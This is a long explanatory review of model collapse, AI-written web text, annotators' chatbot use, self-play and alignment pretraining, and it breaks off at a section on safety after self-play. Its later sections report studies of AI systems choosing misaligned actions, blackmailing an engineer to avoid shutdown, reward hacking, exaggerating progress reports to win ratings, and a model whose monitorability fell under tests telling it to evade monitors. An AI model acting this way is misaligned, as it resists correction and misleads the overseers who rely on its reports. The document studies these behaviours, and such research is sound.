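*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) reports that a single new outside data point per round can be enough to stop the decline in exponential families, however much data the model generates itself. Exponential families are a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. *Physical Review Letters* published the study in May 2026, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*.

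A model trained repeatedly on only its own output can lose variety through chance alone. Suppose a model gives heads a probability x, generates M coin tosses, sets x to the share of heads among them, and repeats. The new x equals the old one on average, but each round adds random error that later rounds don't correct. Every run eventually reaches 0 or 1, after which the model generates only tails or only heads and x never changes again. If x starts at 50%, half of all runs end with only heads.

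Each round moves x by about 1/√M in a random direction. These steps partly cancel out, so over M rounds they move x by about √M × 1/√M = 1, the whole distance from tails to heads. Adding one real toss to each round pulls x towards the truth by only about 1/M, but on average these pulls point the same way, so over M rounds they also add up to about 1. Increasing M shrinks both the random steps and the pulls, so one real toss per round still matters even when the model generates millions.

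Avoiding collapse in this sense does not make the model accurate. For a fair coin and m real tosses per round, the formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive for the long run makes the probability of each value of x proportional to

x^(m−1) × (1 − x)^(m−1)

With one real toss per round, the model does not collapse, but all values of x, its estimated probability of heads, are equally likely, so x is as likely to be near 5% as near 50%. With 50 real tosses per round, x typically stays within about 5 percentage points of the truth. Accuracy depends on the number of outside data points added each round, not their share of the total. Rare events require many more, since something that occurs once in 1,000 real examples will appear only about once in 1,000 rounds if each round adds a single example.

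Like outside data, a prior, which builds an assumption about plausible parameter values into the fit, prevented collapse in some models. It failed in a model of random counts, where outside data worked. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes, and the coin example does not show that one human sentence would protect a language model.

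### Changing how the model learns

Developers can also change the training rule instead of the data. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that used a rule called truncated cross-entropy, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with great confidence. Ordinary training keeps reinforcing these tokens, which are common in model-written text. With the new rule, the share of synthetic data could reportedly be more than 2.3 times as high before models showed signs of collapse.

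The practical value of that multiple depends on the starting limit, since 2.3 times 5% is under 12%, while 2.3 times 40% is over 90%. Such a rule may slow the loss of rare words that are still in the data, but it cannot restore "abacus" once the word is gone or distinguish true sentences from false ones.

### Why a verifier changes the outcome

In the unfiltered loop, correct answers become more or less common by chance. A verifier pushes them in one direction. If it accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, and the model learns to reproduce what it accepts, then

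new odds of a correct answer = (a / b) × old odds

Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The odds of a correct answer double every round, so accuracy rises to 46%, 63% and then 77%. A mediocre verifier can be very useful, as long as it makes mistakes on different answers each time. Repeating the same mistakes can stop progress, as it did for the models that judged their own answers, or make the model worse, as a wrong majority vote can.

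The verifier's decisions add information that the model's own samples lack, so the limit on processing old data does not apply. The perplexity filter in the OLMo 2 study added no such information, because it sorted text by the probability the model assigned to it, which can be high even for a false sentence.

Verifying a model's output preserves only the qualities being checked. In the pencil problem, a model can multiply first or share out the boxes first (12 ÷ 4 = 3, 3 × 8 = 24), and both methods match the answer key. If the second method appears in 5% of correct solutions and the developer keeps 20 of them, there is a 36% chance that none uses it. In that case, the model becomes more accurate but loses a method, by the same mechanism that removed "abacus". This fits the finding that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt but worse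 when both had hundreds.

### Why self-play can still improve a model

Absolute Zero and AlphaProof learn mostly from their own output and improve. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results with model collapse. It studies networks of models that learn from one another and proves, for a range of settings, that a model collapses if it receives data from an unstable source, either directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying that data learned only from stable sources.

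The proof does not cover self-play, but the distinction applies there too. Python's output for a program does not depend on the solver, and Lean accepts the same proofs in the last round as in the first, so their judgements do not get worse as the model changes. AlphaProof also drew a tenth of each training batch from human proofs, so it never completely replaced its old data. R-Zero relies on the solver's own majority vote and has no such fixed source, and its labels became less accurate as the problems got harder.

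Collapse experiments usually test how well a model predicts ordinary text, whereas self-play experiments mostly test mathematics, code and reasoning. Absolute Zero's 15-point gain in mathematics shows that the training loop improved skills that Python could check. A model could make that gain while forgetting rare words or historical facts, which a mathematics test would not detect.

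## What happens when model output returns through the web and users?

In the collapse experiments, researchers knew which text came from a model, but nobody keeps such a record outside those experiments. A crawler can copy a web page that a chatbot wrote, a paid annotator can secretly use a chatbot to do the work, and people who use a model every day may begin to write and choose as it does. Researchers have measured the spread of AI text on web pages far better than annotators' use of chatbots or models' influence on their users.

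### How much of the web is AI text?

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classified 10% of the English-language pages it sampled from the July 2026 Common Crawl snapshot as AI-written or substantially AI-edited. The study sampled 10,000 such pages from each of 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. It scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples, and counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher towards the AI share.

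Many of the other pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center, which published the work, warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, with about 24% of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The analysis covered 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

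They also corrected for detector errors. The simplest correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

where the detection rate is the share of AI pages that the detector catches. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model in which both rates vary with the kind of page. Snapshots from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find, helped them estimate the false-positive rate, and texts of known origin gave them the detection rate. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. It caught only 15% of AI text in other languages, so they used it only on pages with English text.

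### Why the estimates disagree

Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages, more than three times Pew's 10%. Both figures come from the same archive, a month apart, and rely on the same main detector.

Part of the difference comes from which pages were counted. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of what Common Crawl captured. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, counting them would lower the 32.8% to about 19%. The rest of the difference would have to come from AI text that Open Pangram missed. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that false-positive rate, it would flag 10% of pages when 19% contained AI text only if it caught about 48% of the AI pages. Pew scored all the text on a page, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first, so menus and legal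 notices could have diluted Pew's scores enough to cause this.

The higher estimate also has a flaw, since it evidently still includes some false positives after the correction. For 2019, three years before ChatGPT, it gives shares between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites were. The rise of 21.7 percentage points since December 2021 is therefore safer to quote than the share itself.

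The two studies agree better on where the AI text is:

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Detectors are much less reliable on a single page than on a large sample. Pew compared Open Pangram with a commercial version from the same company, and they agreed on 96% of pages. But nearly all pages are human-written, so two detectors that each flagged a few pages at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that they agreed on only about half of the pages that either flagged.

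### Pages, articles and tokens

Another study, by the marketing firm Graphite, looks only at newly published English articles. Visokay and colleagues report that it found the AI share rose sharply at first and then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. According to KTVZ, Graphite splits each article into 500-word pieces and counts the article as AI-generated if more than half of the content appears to be. Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* reports that in Graphite's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI articles. Graphite generated those AI articles with a single model, GPT-4o, so the detector may miss a larger share in practice.

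*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), cited by Pew Research Center, found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. These figures and the estimate of a quarter of all pages can all be roughly right, because they cover different kinds of text and the web as a whole includes many older pages.

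The share of AI text in a training set differs from these figures because it also depends on page length and filtering. Suppose 24 pages in 100 are AI-written, with 600 words each, and the other 76 have 900 words each. AI then accounts for 17% of the words. If the developer's quality filter keeps 20% of the human text but only 10% of the AI text, the share falls to 10%. If the filter scores tidy prose highly and keeps 30% of the AI text instead, the share rises to 24%. Developers also combine new snapshots with old ones, which lowers the share.

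### What the web's AI text does to later models

The growth of AI text on the web has been observed, but the harm to models trained on it is still mostly a projection. The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments that mix a known share of synthetic text into a training set, such as those of Dohmatob and colleagues. In their regression model, raising the synthetic share from 10% to 24% would make the error that more data cannot remove 5.8 times as large.

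That multiple is a poor measure of the damage, because the quality of AI text on the web varies widely, from careful machine translations to invented product reviews. Some people also select and correct the text before a crawler collects it. Someone who picks the best of five drafts and fixes its errors before publishing it is acting as a verifier, unlike someone who fills a spam site with everything the model produces. An experiment that adds one model's raw output to the training data reproduces only the unfiltered case.

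Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme case, future models will write less like people and more like their predecessors. This seems more plausible for style than for ability. Developers can test whether a model solves math problems and train it further if it doesn't, but few benchmarks would detect that a model has lost a regional idiom.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Companies hire annotators to supply human judgement, so it is a particular problem when annotators use AI to do the work. Developers who know that a web page may be synthetic can filter it out, but data from paid annotators arrives labelled as human. This data is also used in post-training, where a relatively small dataset can change a model's behaviour considerably.

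For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The rules forbid AI, which for reviewers includes Grammarly and machine translation. Reviewers look for repeated words, heavy use of em dashes and work finished suspiciously fast. They may not use detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or tell contractors what gave them away. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs over AI use, and Mercor, a third-party employer, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

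Catching annotators who use AI carelessly does not show how many others use it without being detected. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises a *New Scientist* report in which annotators described their methods under false names. "Alice" said chatbot use was easy to hide if you told the chatbot to avoid the usual signs. "Bob" used AI for his tasks and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same, partly from random screenshots of their desktops. "Carol" first used AI to check her work for mistakes, and later had one model write a scenario and another create the accompanying files. A developer would receive that scenario as human work although models had written most of it.

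These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is. In the best-known estimate, from 2023, researchers calculated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work in a test with crowd workers, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. One of the researchers, Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL, says in Fanatical Futurist's *The people tasked with training AI are outsourcing their work to AI* (2023) that he does not expect this to end crowdsourcing. The estimate is too old, and its setting too different, to apply to specialists whose employers monitor them in 2026.

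The effect depends on whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose annotators compare a long answer with a short one of equal quality. People choose the long one half the time, and a chatbot chooses it 70% of the time. If 40% of annotators pass the question to the chatbot, the recorded preference is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%

If some annotators choose between answers by asking a chatbot that favours longer ones, a reward model trained on their choices will favour length too, even though the annotators themselves had no such preference. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if the same proportion use the chatbot.

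Careless work does less damage of this kind. Another contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. If honest annotators prefer the better answer 80% of the time and a tenth of the workforce chooses at random, the workforce as a whole still prefers the better answer 77% of the time. If that tenth always reverses its honest choice, the workforce still prefers the better answer 74% of the time.

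Comparing annotators' answers exposes random choices but not the use of a shared chatbot, because two people who consult the same one will tend to agree. Annotators who use different chatbots may also agree, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement.

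In the *New Scientist* report, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham argues that collapse is a worst case that probably isn't happening, since even 10% human data offsets it. Shumailov's team saw only slight deterioration when it kept 10% of the original text. But that experiment measured how well a model predicts Wikipedia, and did not test whether 10% honest ratings would correct a preference for long answers.

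### When small preferences grow

Users can pass a model's biases back to it without meaning to deceive anyone. They accept a suggested phrase and publish the result, which then appears in the next training set. *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), by Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto, studied systems of this kind and found that how fast a bias grows depends largely on how the model selects its outputs. The bias grows slowly if the outputs match the statistics of the training data, and fast if the model favours the likeliest answer.

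For example, suppose 60% of people call a fizzy drink "soda" and 40% call it "pop". The training set starts with 1,000 of their sentences. Each round adds 500 sentences from people and 500 from a model trained on the set so far. The table shows how common "soda" becomes:

| Rounds | Model matches its data | Model always picks the likelier word | Model always picks the likelier word, and people copy the mix |
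|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 78% |
| 9 | 60% | 78% | 86% |
| 99 | 60% | 80% | 95% |

A model that writes "soda" 60% of the time leaves the average unchanged, though a real model would still add some bias because it never matches its data perfectly. If a model always writes "soda", the word makes up 80% of each new batch. Its share of the training set approaches 80% but can't exceed it, because people who keep their own habits still write "pop" in a fifth of the new sentences.

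That limit disappears if people adopt the proportions in the training set. Round n then multiplies the share of "pop" by (n + ½)/(n + 1), which is always less than 1, so the share slowly falls toward zero. The same arithmetic applies if the model always makes the nurse in a story a woman, but the result is a stereotype rather than a harmless change of vocabulary.

Chatbots are probably closer to the fast case than base models are, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's answers on those it was already more likely to give. If several companies' models favor the same answers, switching between them will not restore much variety for a user.

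### Has human writing changed?

The web does contain more of the phrasing that models favour. Bestvater and colleagues counted several signs per 10,000 words on pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Sign | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
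| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

AI-written pages alone could explain the increase in em dashes, so it is not evidence that people have changed how they write. If a third of the recent pages are AI-written and human writers still use 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words, the AI pages would need to average only about 22 per 10,000 words to produce the whole increase. The use of words typical of AI text has hardly changed since early 2024, although AI text has kept spreading. Newer models may use those words less, or people may delete them because they have become notorious.

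*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, quoted in Western Standard's *AI now writes a third of the internet's new content*, found evidence that semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, falls as AI text increases. This finding, too, describes the web's mixture of human and AI writing. To show that people themselves have changed, researchers need words that certainly came from people, such as unscripted speech recorded before and after chatbots became common. To test separately whether users come to share a model's judgements, researchers could randomly assign people to use a model and then ask for their views without it.

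### Provenance, watermarks and old text

A provenance record describes where a file came from and which tools changed it, often with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. It works best when a document stays intact, because text loses its record as soon as someone copies a paragraph into another page. A missing record does not show that a person wrote the text. An annotator's signature on a task also doesn't show whether the annotator typed out a chatbot's answer.

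A watermark is part of the text itself. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model chooses from that half 65% of the time, the text contains about 130, which ordinary text almost never reaches. If someone then rewrites half the words, the count falls to about 115. Around 2% of ordinary texts also reach that count, so a detector that flags it would produce millions of false alarms across the billions of pages on the web.

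A company can use its watermark key to remove its own output from a web crawl, but it needs other companies' cooperation to identify text from their models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. Watermarking could therefore reduce the problem, mainly for unedited text from large providers.

Detectors need no cooperation, and they can clean a dataset even though they are unreliable for judging individual authors. Suppose 24 of 100 pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly removes 2% of the human pages. The AI share falls from 24% to 6%. The same error rate is much more serious when a detector is used to judge a person's work. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026, when the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using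 AI.

Choosing only well-connected sites is a cruder filter. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by the links they receive, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most connected group and 27.5% in the least connected. The top group includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two least connected groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text. A developer who dropped both would lose most of the pages from small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. On these figures, about one in six of the remaining pages would contain AI text.

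Archives offer the strongest guarantee. Common Crawl has stored pages since 2008, and a page it captured in 2021 cannot contain text from ChatGPT, whatever date the page displays. Developers who keep these archives also retain the kind of original data that limited the damage in the accumulation experiments. But a model cannot learn about a law passed in 2025 or a word coined after 2021 from a 2021 archive. Developers need recent text for that, and they must establish its origin without an early capture date.

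## What does human data do for a model's behaviour?

Developers who search old archives for human writing are trying to protect a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. Human text contains manners, opinions and habits of explanation, and a model may learn these along with skills such as arithmetic. One way to find out what human examples contribute is to remove them and see what changes.

### Two models that learned without human examples

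Early versions of AlphaGo started with thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) introduced as the strongest version, started with random moves and the rules of Go. In each position it searched through possible continuations. Training then adjusted its network to predict the move the search had chosen and the winner of the game. A better network made the next search stronger, so the moves it learned from kept improving.

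After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) also describes a network trained on human games. That network predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero played better. Playing unlike a person does no harm in Go, because the rules determine the winner whether or not anyone understands the moves.

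An assistant does have to be understood. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required layout. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final score as 71.0%, but the current version of the DeepSeek paper has the higher figure.)

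The reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues think this happened because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. The reward took no account of language, so nothing discouraged the model from mixing them. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. The developers fixed these problems in four steps:

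1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had corrected.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, such as writing.
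4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning that added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
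| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The readable examples raised instruction following by 25 points but lowered the AIME score by 19. The developers attribute the AIME drop to the small number of examples. DeepSeek-R1 later recovered the loss on AIME but never regained R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad or GPQA. The language reward also lowered accuracy slightly.

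People supplied only part of what the developers added, so the apparent trade of some skill for human manners can't be attributed to human data alone. The language reward is a formula, and the helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. The largest gain on everyday requests came in the step that used this reward model. Human data also influenced R1-Zero, because its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Those tokens also included web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written.

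### A cast of characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, that a model's good manners come from the characters in human text. To predict the next line of a story or a forum argument, a model has to estimate what the writer knows, wants and is like. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate a huge range of people, fictional characters and machines, which they call personas. Post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant that users talk to.

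On this account, every training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. In its strictest form, the idea is that training updates the probability of each possible character c after the model learns to give reply y to request x:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Suppose the model initially gives a 99% probability to a helpful programmer and 1% to a malicious one. Developers then train it on code with a security hole nobody asked for. If a helpful programmer would write such code 0.5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, the probability of the malicious character rises to about 50%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, both characters would write it about equally often and the probabilities would hardly change. Experiments show the same pattern, in that training on unrequested insecure code can make a model express hostile wishes on unrelated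 subjects, but training on the same code with a request for it does not. Marks and colleagues still consider this strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence as a whole.

Some model behaviour is hard to explain without human text. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them. Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same pattern exists in the base models before post-training.

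But the account is difficult to refute, because Marks and colleagues treat human-like behaviour as support for it and attribute strange mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model failing to play its character well. Another of their experiments fits the account less easily. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the result that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. Its base model had no such bias, so post-training had affected how the model wrote the user's lines as well as the Assistant's.

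Self-play in Go also shows that a network can learn to pursue a goal with no human character to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could make personas less useful for predicting behaviour, although they noticed no such change in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Changing how the text depicts AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models learn how an AI behaves from their training text. The study pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

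The researchers then described situations to each model as an AI assistant and offered it two actions. In one, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
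|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was closer to having no overall preference than to being malicious. Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The drop to 6% in the second column matters most, because the model was not trained on any documents written for those questions.

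Part of the difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model given extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, perhaps because it is easier to train a model away from behaviour it can recognise. The good examples lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

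Models wrote all the added documents, so the share of human text fell while behaviour improved. This means what the text depicts can matter more than who wrote it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result at Anthropic. In a fictional test, Claude models had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute the blackmail to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned from its pretraining text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on model-written stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from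 65% to 19%.

Explaining the reasons for good conduct also mattered more than showing examples of it. Across three such tests, training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct lowered the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind each decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude generated these examples too, so humans mainly contributed the constitution and the instructions for applying it.

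### How easily later training overrides it

Documents seem to influence a model most when later training leaves a question open. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly such values hold. They invented a shipping company whose dispatcher can either follow a charter of fair rules or maximise profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive was right. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the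 charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with decisions that put profit first. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about the charter would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

The type of training also mattered. In a smaller model that did not write out its reasoning, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous decisions. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that improvements from their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Both results can hold, because Anthropic's later training also rewarded good conduct, while the dispatcher's reward was the same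 whichever motive it followed.

Developers who use less human data therefore have reason to be cautious. Pretraining on human text can give a model a sense of what people value, but a small amount of later data can change how it acts. The dispatcher experiments are artificial, and the companies' own methods may work better, as Baines and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a longer reinforcement learning stage gives a badly chosen reward more chances to change the model's behaviour.

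### Who chooses the reward?

David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about a future with less human data. According to VentureBeat's summary of *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems will rely less and less on human data and will improve by interacting with the world. They expect experience to take these systems beyond what human data can teach, and they propose adjusting an agent's reward as users express what they want.

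In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, closer to the game-playing system MuZero than to today's language models. He strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. Learning from experience makes an agent better at obtaining its reward, but someone still has to choose a reward that produces the behaviour people want.

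The evidence supports Silver and Sutton's claim that agents can learn skills from experience wherever a fixed rule can determine success. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go, AlphaProof used the Lean proof checker, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used an answer key. None of these systems shows that experience can teach an agent to give good advice, because nobody has an equivalent rule for judging advice.

User feedback could fill the gap, but it measures only what users notice. Suppose people rate an agent that helps them sleep better. Honest reports get an average of 7 out of 10. Reports that exaggerate the user's progress get 9, but 0 if the user finds out. If 10% of users find out, exaggerated reports average 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so training favours them. Honest reports get the higher average only if more than 22% of users find out. A developer who relied on the ratings would think the agent was improving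 and see no reason to adjust the reward.

Cursor's corrections to Composer's reward rules show that people can adjust a reward in practice. But Composer's mistakes were minor, and it did nothing to hide them. An agent that could hide its behaviour, or do serious harm before anyone reacted, would be harder to correct.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects old failures to return because developers write reward functions in code instead of natural language. Constitutional AI is a partial counterexample because its principles are written in ordinary English, but a model that acts as judge can also be exploited. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final round, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. They say that how to reward tasks such as writing is still an open problem.

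A judge of this kind also understands English principles only because it learned from human text. An agent that started from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, would not know what "sleep better" means to a person, so its designers would have to express that in the reward. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest against agents with no human pretraining and weaker against language models that later learn from experience. Even then, Silver and Sutton's proposal replaces human text, tasks and answers but still depends on human judgement, which is the hardest input to check.

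### When reasoning becomes harder to read

People can judge an agent more reliably if they can read how it reached a decision. A chain of thought helps them do so, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card described a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect such signs compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

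According to OpenAI's safety overview, the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

This result and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's do not establish that reasoning becomes unreadable as the human share of training data falls, because Astra differs from earlier models in other ways that could have the same effect. Its looped architecture passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more computation without writing anything down. Forkast also reports that controllability, a measure of how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. A model with more control over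 its written reasoning may be better at keeping incriminating steps out of it.

It is also uncertain whether the architecture is responsible. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, not because it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Without published figures for the human share of Astra's and its predecessor's training data, outsiders cannot tell whether that share fell, let alone whether a fall caused the change. A convincing test would train models with the same architecture and amount of reinforcement learning on different shares of human data, then compare how well monitors detect misconduct in each.

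DeepSeek's results also suggest that the reward may matter more than the amount of human text. R1-Zero's base model was trained on trillions of tokens of readable prose, yet R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to follow under a reward that checked only the answer and the format. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account predicts legible reasoning. It would if the model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, but not if the model treats it as a private calculation.

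Readable reasoning can still mislead a monitor. In the shipping experiment, a model that wrote out its thoughts often considered the charter and sometimes quoted it, then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

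## Can training on its own data make a model less safe?

Training on self-generated data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data looks harmless. Researchers measure this by sending the model the same harmful requests before and after training. They report either the compliance rate (the share of requests the model answers) or the safe rate (the share of responses that a judge, usually another model, rates as harmless).

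### Safety scores before and after self-play

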